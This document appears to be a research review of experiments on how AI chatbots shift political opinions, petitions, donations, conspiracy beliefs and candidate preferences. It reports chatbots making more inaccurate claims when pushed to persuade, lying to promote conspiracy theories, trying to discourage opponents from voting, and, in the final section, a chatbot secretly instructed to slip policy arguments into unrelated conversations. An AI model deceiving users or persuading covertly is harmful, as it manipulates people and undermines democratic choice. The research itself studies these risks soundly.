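Reward modelling uses a second model to score the first one's answers. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on some 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the user's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. According to the July 2025 preprint of the levers study, a small version of Meta's Llama shifted opinions by about 9 points with this method, up from 6 without it. That made it at least as persuasive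 as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many models of this size can run on a laptop, so a propagandist could use one without relying on a company that might refuse. Commercial models gained less from the reward model, possibly because their draft replies were too similar for choosing among them to make much difference.

The researchers prompted chatbots to use one of eight strategies. The basic prompt, simply to be as persuasive as possible, moved opinion by 8.3 points, and a prompt to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Two strategies that psychologists and campaigners recommend did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views at length. Both may still work when people use them, since users may not believe that a chatbot's interest in them is sincere.

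Personalization had the smallest significant effect, although fear of it has dominated public debate since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy claimed to target voters by personality. The researchers gave the chatbots a participant's initial rating and reasons, and in some versions age, gender, party and other details. They also trained models on such data. No method added more than 1 point. Personalized arguments can do much better than generic ones only if different arguments persuade different people, and the result suggests that people differ little in this way.

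### Information density and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues define information density as the number of fact-checkable claims a chatbot makes in a conversation. "Britain introduced a levy on sugary drinks in 2018" counts as a claim, but an opinion such as "a sugar tax would be fair" does not. Density was the best predictor of persuasiveness in the study. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30-point shift in opinion (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.38). At that rate, a chatbot that made 20 claims instead of 10 would move opinion by 3 more points.

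The researchers randomly assigned the prompts, so they can be confident that asking for facts produced both more claims and larger shifts in opinion. The study does not prove that the extra claims caused the larger shifts, because the same prompt could also have made the answers longer, more specific or more authoritative, and the researchers did not vary the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. The correlation between density and persuasion across strategies was 0.77, but with so few strategies its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. The evidence is better across the whole set of models, prompts and training methods, where differences in density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects, and for 75% among commercial models.

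The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100, and they counted those scoring above 50 as accurate. Its ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. By this fairly lenient standard, 81% of claims were accurate.

The most persuasive versions were less accurate. When the prompt asked for facts, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the figures in the last experiment were 72% and 82%. The reward model lowered the accuracy of the open models by 2.2 percentage points. The newer GPT-4o was 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one.

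The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. Such a chatbot would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at first. It would make about 22.5 claims per conversation, of which nearly seven (30%) would be inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and about one inaccurate claim (16%) for the average version.

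False claims do not seem to be what makes these chatbots persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive, but this is a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all versions, inaccurate claims also added nothing to persuasiveness once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. More likely, a model pushed to produce many claims also produces worse ones. It might use up the well-established facts that support its position and go on to doubtful figures, though the researchers did not test this. Models can also become more accurate without becoming less persuasive, as the open models did when supervised fine-tuning raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points.

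### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

These experiments compared chatbots with one another, not with people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, which found that AI systems were on average no more persuasive than human communicators. The paper's own experiments, with newer models and 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, found that AI was more persuasive than expert humans.

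In the first three of the four experiments, participants had a typed conversation about one of ten British policies without being told whether the other party was a person or a chatbot. The chatbots ran on models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were prompted to give facts. The control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

The researchers tried to make the human side as strong as possible. They ran a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against AI. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

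| Persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coaching brought 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them how far each of their conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness improved by only about 1 point, which was not significant. The last two leads in the table are not directly comparable, because the researchers calculated the figure for coached debaters within a single experiment. On that basis, AI's lead fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it. The most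 persuasive individual, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI.

AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed (a difference of 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. Under the restrictions, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was or how well they felt understood. AI therefore seems to persuade more because it delivers more material in the same conversation.

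This is further evidence for the role of information density, but the restriction changed length, speed and number of claims together. It also suggests that additional claims have diminishing returns, since removing 25 claims reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or about 0.17 points per claim, well below the 0.30 in the levers study. When Hackenburg and colleagues included both the number of words and the number of claims in one statistical model, claims were more strongly related to persuasion.

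Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. They were hardly more likely to think a persuader had lied when a larger share of the claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05), and they felt they had learned just as much when claims were inaccurate as when they were accurate. Audiences are therefore unlikely to correct a persuasive chatbot, and its accuracy depends mainly on the people who build and deploy it.

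The rules of the experiment favoured AI in some respects. Conversations took place in writing between strangers, so a canvasser who is good at reading faces could not use that skill. The researchers disabled pasting to keep people from using AI-generated text, but this also kept them from using prepared passages. The results therefore apply much more to text messages and online chat than to persuasion in person or between friends.

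The most important qualification is that the effects fade. In the levers study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, the researchers recontacted people from the experiments with debaters and canvassers, and 2,782 answered, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. An effect that lasts for months is unlikely to reflect only a wish to please the researchers, but little of the effect of one conversation remains. The effects of repeated conversations might add up, but these experiments did not test that. Velez and colleagues measured an effect of 0.36 standard deviations from a single overt conversation but little effect from eight weeks of stealth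 persuasion in everyday use.

### Petitions and donations

People can change their answer to a survey question without taking any action, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. The researchers counted only participants who finished signing on a separate website, which required them to enter their name and email address and accept updates from the organisation.

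In the first of two experiments, people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than those who had discussed a neutral topic with one. In the second, which used different strategies, the difference was 19.7 points. The chatbots also increased donations to the organisations behind the petitions, but only by about 8 pence per person in the first experiment.

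The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, and neither differs significantly from zero. In the second experiment, the prompt asking for facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at producing signatures, with an effect of 16.2 percentage points. The largest effect on signatures, 23.7 points, came from a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies, including techniques such as helping people plan when and how they will act.

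These correlations are less conclusive than they look, because they rest on only eight or fifteen data points and the strategies differed little in how many signatures they produced. The pattern is partly explained by the fact that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who already did. A chatbot could therefore affect politics by getting sympathisers to act, without changing many minds. Political scientists call this mobilization, and experiments that measure only opinions will not detect it.

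The fourth experiment in the work with debaters and canvassers also measured an action. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, about three times the 6.6 pence increase from talking to a canvasser. The researchers had told the model to explain what a donation achieves in practice. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1 to keep or give away, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect. Because the donations were tiny and signing a petition takes only a minute, neither experiment shows that a chatbot could persuade people to give up much money or time.

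### Conversations about conspiracy theories

Experiments with chatbots have cast doubt on psychologists' long-held view that facts have little effect on people who believe in conspiracy theories. The view rested on the idea that such beliefs serve emotional or social needs. In the usual design, participants describe a conspiracy theory they believe and explain why, and a model summarizes this in one statement. Participants rate their confidence in the statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot that argues against it, and then rate their confidence again. The method comes from a 2024 study in which the reduction in belief lasted at least two months.

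Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) used this design in *Just the Facts* with 2,193 Americans to find out why it works. In their second experiment, average confidence fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, compared with 1.4 points after a conversation about an unrelated subject such as cats and dogs. Among people who began above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it.

In the first experiment, the researchers changed one feature at a time. The standard conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points. The result was about the same when they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, when they presented the exchange as a debate, and when they told the model to inform rather than persuade. The only change that made a clear difference was making the model persuade without evidence or reasoning. It then used stories, analogies and appeals to emotion, and belief fell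 by 3.8 points. Costello and colleagues note that chatbots arguing for candidates in Canada and Poland also became much less persuasive without factual claims.

This is stronger evidence that facts matter than the correlation in the levers study, because the researchers deliberately removed the facts. But it does not show that more facts are always better. In another version, they told the model to be brief, which halved the length of the conversation and reduced the number of claims from about 26 to 18. If each claim were worth 0.30 points, the effect should have shrunk by about 2.6 points. Instead, it was estimated to be 2.7 points larger than in the standard version, with an interval for the difference from 1.5 points smaller to 6.9 points larger. The comparison is rough, since a rate measured on British policies may not apply to conspiracy theories. Still, a few claims that address a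 believer's own reasons may produce most of the effect.

A single message written for the individual was an estimated 79% as persuasive as a full conversation, although the true figure could be anywhere from 58% to 101%.

Other experiments suggest that the method works on politically sensitive beliefs. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Their confidence in the claims fell. Tailoring the arguments to their values worked no better than tailoring the information, which fits the small effect of personalization in the British experiments. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that belief fell substantially among 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Uko (2026) reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that researchers have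 also used such a chatbot against theories that are still emerging.

Conspiracy believers do not seem to change their minds merely because they defer to a machine. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some participants that the chatbot was a human expert, and their belief fell about as much as other participants' did. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found larger effects among people who trust AI more, but belief still fell by about 11 points among those with low trust.

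Chatbots can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a theory and randomly assigned them to a model that argued for it or against it. The researchers allowed the models to lie. Belief rose substantially among participants whose model argued for the theory and fell substantially among those whose model argued against it, and the models arguing against it were not consistently more persuasive. Participants rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative, and they trusted AI more afterward.

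Some results were more favourable to accurate beliefs. Arguments against a conspiracy theory produced more large changes of mind than arguments for one, and a later correction reversed the effect of the arguments in favour. When participants wrote mock social media posts, conversations debunking a theory greatly improved the posts, while conversations promoting one had little effect. An instruction to give only accurate information made the models much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. These protections depend on the company or the person who writes the prompt, and someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the instruction out.

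## Chatbots arguing for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland

The British experiments mostly concerned policies, but researchers have also had chatbots argue for candidates before three national elections. Most voters already had an opinion of the candidates. Their preferences moved by a few points in the United States and by more in Canada and Poland. Other experiments suggest that chatbots are less persuasive when people get a short warning beforehand.

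### Three elections and a ballot measure

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) reports an experiment with 2,306 Americans in late summer 2024. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (leaning towards Kamala Harris) to 100 (leaning towards Donald Trump), exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for Harris or Trump, and then placed themselves on the scale again. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada, with chatbots arguing for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, with chatbots arguing for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki.

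The system prompt told the model to be positive, respectful and fact-based, to start by acknowledging the participant's views, and to tailor its arguments to a topic the participant cared about. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

Bailey and Torres (2025) reported in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. People who talked to a chatbot for the candidate they already supported changed little.

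The table gives the gap between the two chatbot groups' average ratings after the conversation. For Canada and Poland, it also gives the gap when the researchers told the models not to use specific facts.

| Vote | Participants | Gap between groups (points) | Gap without facts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | not tested |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
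| Polish president, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

News reports often give the effect in Canada and Poland as about 10 points, which is the gap between two groups that chatbots pushed in opposite directions. Each chatbot moved its own group by about 5 points. The equivalent figure in the United States is about 1.5 points, only slightly more than the 1-point effect of an average advertisement in the experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck. The American effect seems large mainly among Trump supporters, who shifted by 3.9 points, about four times the effect of an advertisement.

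Lin and colleagues suggest that the American effect was smaller because voters had already heard a lot about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris. They also found smaller effects among people who were more involved in politics, which fits Zaller's argument that attentive people reject more of the messages they receive.

Chatbots shifted opinions more on a less familiar question. In the week before the 2024 election, 501 people in Massachusetts discussed a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic substances with a chatbot. Among the 193 without extreme views, those whose chatbot argued for a yes vote ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those whose chatbot argued for a no vote. People with strong views talked either to a chatbot that argued against their position or to one that argued cats are better than dogs. The opposing chatbot moved strong opponents of legalization by 14.8 points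 and strong supporters by 5.6.

### Votes, turnout and the following month

The conversations also changed how people said they would vote. In the United States, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points in the pro-Harris group, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points in the pro-Trump group. In Canada, the pro-Carney chatbot raised Carney's share by 5.0 points, and the pro-Poilievre chatbot raised Poilievre's by 7.2. David Rand, a senior author, said roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). That proportion is close to the gap between the two groups but higher than the net change from either Canadian chatbot.

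The American chatbots also encouraged their candidate's supporters to vote and tried to discourage opponents from voting, for example by arguing that a single vote makes no difference. Supporters became about 2.5 points more likely, on a 100-point scale, to say they would vote. The attempts to discourage opponents had no detectable effect.

The researchers contacted the American participants again more than a month later, and 84% responded. To estimate how much of the effect remained, they compared each person's immediate change in candidate preference with that person's change from the starting point at the follow-up. On average, 34% of the immediate change remained. If the effect had vanished among those who did not respond, the figure would be 25%.

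A direct comparison of the two chatbot groups is less convincing. It gives a similar estimate, 26% of the original gap, but this is only about 0.75 points and does not differ significantly from zero. Lin and colleagues argue that the direct comparison has too little statistical power to detect such a small effect. Their preferred method has more power, but it relies on a correlation between two changes in the same person rather than on random assignment alone. A small part of the effect probably lasted.

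### The referees' objections

In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a peer review file published by *Nature*, one referee doubted that the results would hold in a real campaign, because people who join online survey panels and agree to talk to a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments. The authors agreed that this was possible and added that campaigns would find it hard to get their opponents' supporters to talk to a chatbot at all.

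Another objection was that a committed voter who moves from 100 to 98 has barely changed their view. The results on voting intentions partly address this, but they are also only survey answers, and the researchers did not measure actual votes. They debriefed participants before the election to avoid influencing it.

Two of the referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, noted that a rating of 50 on the scale could mean liking both candidates equally or disliking both equally. A shift towards Harris could therefore reflect a better opinion of Harris or a worse one of Trump.

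A referee also complained that the researchers had tested dozens of outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. The researchers first replied that their main predictions did not need a correction, but later added one. The main effects on candidate preference remained statistically significant by a wide margin.

### Persuading without facts

In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some models to argue in general terms, without specific facts about a candidate's qualifications or policies. This cut the gap between the groups by more than half in Canada and by more than three quarters in Poland. Without these facts, the pro-Nawrocki model had no significant effect overall, but it moved Nawrocki's own supporters 3.3 points towards Trzaskowski.

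Other changes made little difference. In Poland, the chatbots were about as persuasive when the researchers told them not to personalize their arguments, or gave them no advice on how to persuade. The choice of model (GPT, DeepSeek or, in Canada, Llama) did not significantly change the average effect either.

One referee found the no-facts instructions confusing because they told the model to focus on a candidate's qualifications while avoiding specific facts. The instructions may therefore have made the model worse at arguing in general. The researchers' analysis of the conversations supports this concern, since models without facts also asked fewer thought-provoking questions and answered fewer objections in advance. Chatbots restricted in this way were less persuasive, but the missing facts may not explain all of the drop.

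### Less accurate claims for candidates on the right

Lin and colleagues had a model from the search company Perplexity check the chatbots' statements online and rate their accuracy from 0 to 100. Most statements were fairly accurate, but statements supporting the right-leaning candidate scored lower in all three countries. The difference was 22.5 points in the United States, about 6 in Poland and about 2 in Canada with the standard prompt. In Massachusetts, arguments for and against psychedelics were about equally accurate.

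The accuracy gap in the United States was widest in the first message and narrowed as the pro-Trump model became more accurate over the conversation. The researchers also gave 12 other models the opening messages of 400 participants, and all 12 were less accurate when arguing for Trump.

In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) attribute the gap to imbalances in what the models have learned. A model may have learned fewer accurate points in favour of one candidate, or more false ones. Rand, quoted in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, thinks that fact-heavy chatbots run out of good facts. If that happens sooner for one candidate, the two explanations are the same. The experiments tested neither explanation.

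The checking model could also be biased. Its ratings of 207 news articles correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers (0.79), and a panel of 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans agreed on average with its verdicts on 80 of the chatbots' statements. But the panel saw each verdict before judging it, which may have encouraged agreement. Some of the statements were closer to opinion than fact. The checker gave 0 out of 100 to passages praising Trump's integrity and Harris's transparency, partly because they were one-sided. The scores therefore reflect one-sidedness as well as falsehood, and the size of the American gap is less certain than its direction.

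The less accurate chatbots were not more persuasive. The pro-Trump chatbot persuaded opponents less than the pro-Harris chatbot did, and in Canada and Poland the chatbots for the two sides had similar effects.

### Seven models against campaign advertisements

Lin and colleagues compared their chatbots with advertisements from earlier studies, which had different participants and questions. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They tested seven leading models of 2025 in two experiments with 19,145 Americans in total. The topics were a $15 federal minimum wage and charging illegal immigrants the lower in-state rate for college tuition.

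In the first experiment, in August 2025, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video arguing for the tuition policy, and others talked to a chatbot that argued for it. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. The chatbots also argued against the minimum wage increase, but a technical fault left the video on that issue blank. The researchers instead used a result from their earlier study, adjusted for differences between the samples, to estimate that an advertisement would have moved opinion by 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

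The chatbots had more time to make their case, since the model wrote over 600 words in a typical conversation. Even the video moved opinion far more than the average presidential advertisement, probably because it was about a policy rather than a well-known candidate.

In the second experiment, in November 2025, chatbots argued against each participant's existing view. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people who took the position it argued for.

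| Model | Overall | Towards the Democratic position | Towards the Republican position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 26.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 16.9 | 7.9 |

Claude also came first in August, when the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. Grok came last on immigration but was slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 on the minimum wage.

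All four models in the table were more persuasive when they argued for the Democratic position. This does not prove that they argue better for the left, because they argued for each position only with people who rejected it, and those who rejected the Democratic position may have held their views less firmly. Chen and colleagues say the choice of topics and the kind of people who join Prolific could also have caused the difference. Comparing Trump and Harris supporters in the candidate experiment is difficult for the same reason, since the two groups may differ in more than the candidate they support. The effects in Canada and Poland were similar for both sides, which suggests that chatbots are not generally more persuasive when they argue for the left.

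In British research, a prompt asking for facts worked best, but Chen and colleagues found no overall benefit from the same prompt. It raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. Without the prompt, GPT-5 often urged people to take some action, such as contacting a representative, and such appeals were associated with larger changes of opinion. The researchers did not assign these appeals at random, so the chatbots may have made more of them to people who were already changing their minds.

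### Accusations of bias and warnings

People may resist a chatbot they think is working against their side. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* with 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control makes good housing more affordable. ChatGPT tried to correct each person's view in three rounds of messages.

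Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. A stronger version added facts linking Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to that party, and a photograph of him beside Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points without a warning, 0.93 after the milder warning and 0.86 after the stronger one. The warnings thus reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. Among people who had strongly held the misconception, 34% reversed their view without a warning and 22% after the stronger one.

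Participants who read the stronger message wrote more and argued more. But the chatbot was correcting misconceptions, so the accusation of bias made people more resistant to information that most economists would consider accurate. A politician could use the same tactic against any chatbot that gives inconvenient answers.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned people that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. The warning named no party. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, chatbots argued about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions. The warning reduced persuasion by an estimated 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%), and people's general trust in AI did not fall significantly. Telling participants which side the chatbot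 would take added no detectable protection.

The estimate of 48% depends on how the researchers averaged the results. The warning reduced the shift by an average of 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, and the average shift without a warning was 8.4 points, which would suggest a reduction of about a quarter. The two averages weight the topics differently, so this is only a rough check, but "about half" may be too high.

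Labelling a chatbot as AI does not seem to make it less persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), support for a policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with one, although nearly everyone shown the label remembered it. Warning people that someone has told the chatbot to persuade them may help more. But participants in the candidate experiments knew this and still shifted their views, and warnings failed in experiments with biased writing tools.

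### When one side or both sides use chatbots

The effect on an election depends on how many people each side's chatbot reaches, as well as how persuasive it is:

net gain for A = (reach of A × effect of A) − (reach of B × effect of B)

Suppose 10 million people vote in a contest between candidates A and B, and only A has a chatbot. It talks to 10% of the voters and raises A's share among them by 5 percentage points, as the pro-Carney chatbot did for Carney. A gains 50,000 votes (10,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.05). If these all come from B, A's lead grows by 100,000 votes, or 1 percentage point. If only a third of the effect lasts until election day, the lead grows by about a third of a point.

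If B has an equally persuasive chatbot that reaches a different 10% of voters, each side gains 50,000 votes from the other and the result does not change, although 100,000 people have changed their vote. If B's chatbot reaches only 5%, A's lead still grows by half a point. The outcome is harder to predict if the same people talk to both chatbots, which these experiments did not test.

Even when both campaigns have the same technology and reach, one can gain more than the other. In an evenly divided electorate where each American chatbot reached 10% of the other side's supporters, the average preference would move about 0.12 points towards Harris (0.10 × (3.9 − 1.5) ÷ 2). Accusations of bias could also give one side an advantage. If B's campaign used them to make A's chatbot 28% less persuasive, while B's chatbot kept its full effect, A would gain 36,000 votes and B 50,000, giving B a lead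 of 0.28 percentage points.

These calculations assume that chatbots reach people who might change their vote. If each campaign's chatbot attracts mainly people who already support that campaign, it will change few preferences and may mostly raise turnout. Even when two campaigns' effects on the vote count cancel out, voters on both sides may go on believing the campaigns' false claims.

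## Eight weeks with a secretly persuasive chatbot

In the experiments on policies and candidates, the researchers arranged the political conversations. A company that wanted to influence its users would have to wait for them to raise a suitable subject, or raise it itself and risk detection. Velez and colleagues tested this situation in the summer of 2026, citing an incident in which the chatbot Grok brought up South African politics in unrelated conversations. They built a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Over eight weeks, its arguments moved opinion about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation did.

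### How the experiment worked

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, completed the first survey and signed up. The chatbot resembled ChatGPT and similar products, with web search, voice conversations and a phone version, and participants could import their preferences from a chatbot they already used. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, or on Claude Sonnet 5 if the user chose the advanced mode. For about four weeks, the researchers paid participants to use it for tasks such as planning a trip, so that they would get used to it and trust it.

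On 4 August the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

| Group | People | Chatbot used for eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Hidden instruction to argue about basic income | Autumn |
| Overt | 632 | Unmodified | Openly persuasive, about basic income |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | Autumn |

In both kinds of persuasion, the chatbot argued for basic income with people who had opposed it and against it with people who had supported it. The researchers randomly chose which side it argued with neutral participants. Everyone received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

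The model had a hidden instruction to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. At most once in each such conversation, it was to mention basic income in passing and add one or two sentences for or against it. If no opening arose, it was to leave the subject alone. A second model checked each mention, and the software deleted closing paragraphs in which the mention looked forced.

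Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected opinions about it to move easily. Politicians rarely discuss it, so few Americans have firm views, and it is relevant to many everyday conversations about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible interest in the policy, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, chairs a non-profit that has studied it. *The right message can shift support for universal basic income* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey experiment that supports the choice. Among more than 2,000 Americans, messages about equality and family tradition shifted attitudes across party lines.

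### How many people the argument reached

The researchers had expected the chatbot to mention basic income to nearly everyone in the stealth group, but after five weeks it had done so with only a third of them, so they changed the platform for all three groups. On 9 September they added an economics story to each user's daily news digest, and a week later they put suggestions for conversations about economics and personal finance on the home page.

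By the end, basic income had come up in at least one conversation for 60% of the stealth group, though the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching 60% without the changes would have taken 11 more weeks.

Arguments for basic income fitted into conversations more easily than arguments against it. People whose chatbot favoured the policy averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for people whose chatbot opposed it. The arguments against it were also weaker, since they often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits.

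Most other political subjects would have given the chatbot fewer chances to persuade users. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. The war in Iran came up in 0.7%, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

### The effects of stealth and overt persuasion

The final survey asked participants three questions about basic income before the conversation in the survey and again after it. The researchers combined the answers into an index. To measure stealth persuasion, they compared the stealth group's first answers with those of the two groups that had used the unmodified chatbot. To measure overt persuasion, they compared the overt and control groups' second answers. All shifts in the table are in the direction the chatbot argued, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

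| Outcome | Stealth persuasion, eight weeks | Overt persuasion, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Index of three questions, in SD | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Yes-or-no version of one question, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The last row uses a question about paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month. The researchers counted support as a vote for the proposal, and neutral or opposed answers as votes against it.

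The stealth effect is so small that it could be zero. Velez and colleagues call it statistically significant because they had planned a one-sided test, which counts only movement in the direction the chatbot argued, and the p-value was 0.025. A two-sided test would give about 0.05, the usual threshold. The seven weekly surveys during the experiment, which included only one of the three questions, showed no significant effect and no clear growth over time.

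Even if the effect is real, it is no larger than the average advertisement's effect in the experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck. Velez and colleagues note that an effect of this size could still matter in a close election.

### From the assigned group to the people reached

To estimate the effect on the people reached, the researchers divided the intent-to-treat effect of 0.034 SD by the share of people who heard the argument because of the hidden instruction:

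effect on people reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The 0.51 is the difference between the stealth group and the other two groups in the share of people to whom the chatbot argued its assigned side at least once. It is lower than the 60% who encountered any mention of basic income, partly because some mentions did not clearly take that side. Velez and colleagues report a result of 0.068 SD (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14).

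Besides random assignment, the calculation assumes that the hidden instruction affected opinions only through conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. If hedged mentions also moved people toward that side, 0.07 is too high, because it comes from dividing the total effect among too few people. The calculation also assumes that the instruction did not stop anyone from hearing the argument who would otherwise have heard it. This is very plausible, because fewer than 1% of people with the unmodified chatbot heard such an argument.

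### Why rarity does not explain the whole gap

If the stealth arguments had been as persuasive as the overt conversation, reaching 51% of the group would have produced an effect of about 0.18 SD (0.51 × 0.36). The actual effect was about a fifth of that, so the arguments must also have had less influence on the people who encountered them.

Their brevity is one likely reason. In a typical stealth conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. The British experiments found that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information, and an aside of one or two sentences can't contain much.

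The stealth effect may also have faded. The researchers measured the overt effect immediately, but weeks could pass between a stealth argument and the final survey. The estimated effect on people reached was 0.14 SD among the 24% of respondents who had a conversation with an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before the survey, and 0.09 SD for openings within the previous seven days. These people may differ from others in ways that affect the result, since the researchers did not randomize who talked about money just before the survey. But even the 24-hour estimate is only about two-fifths of the overt effect.

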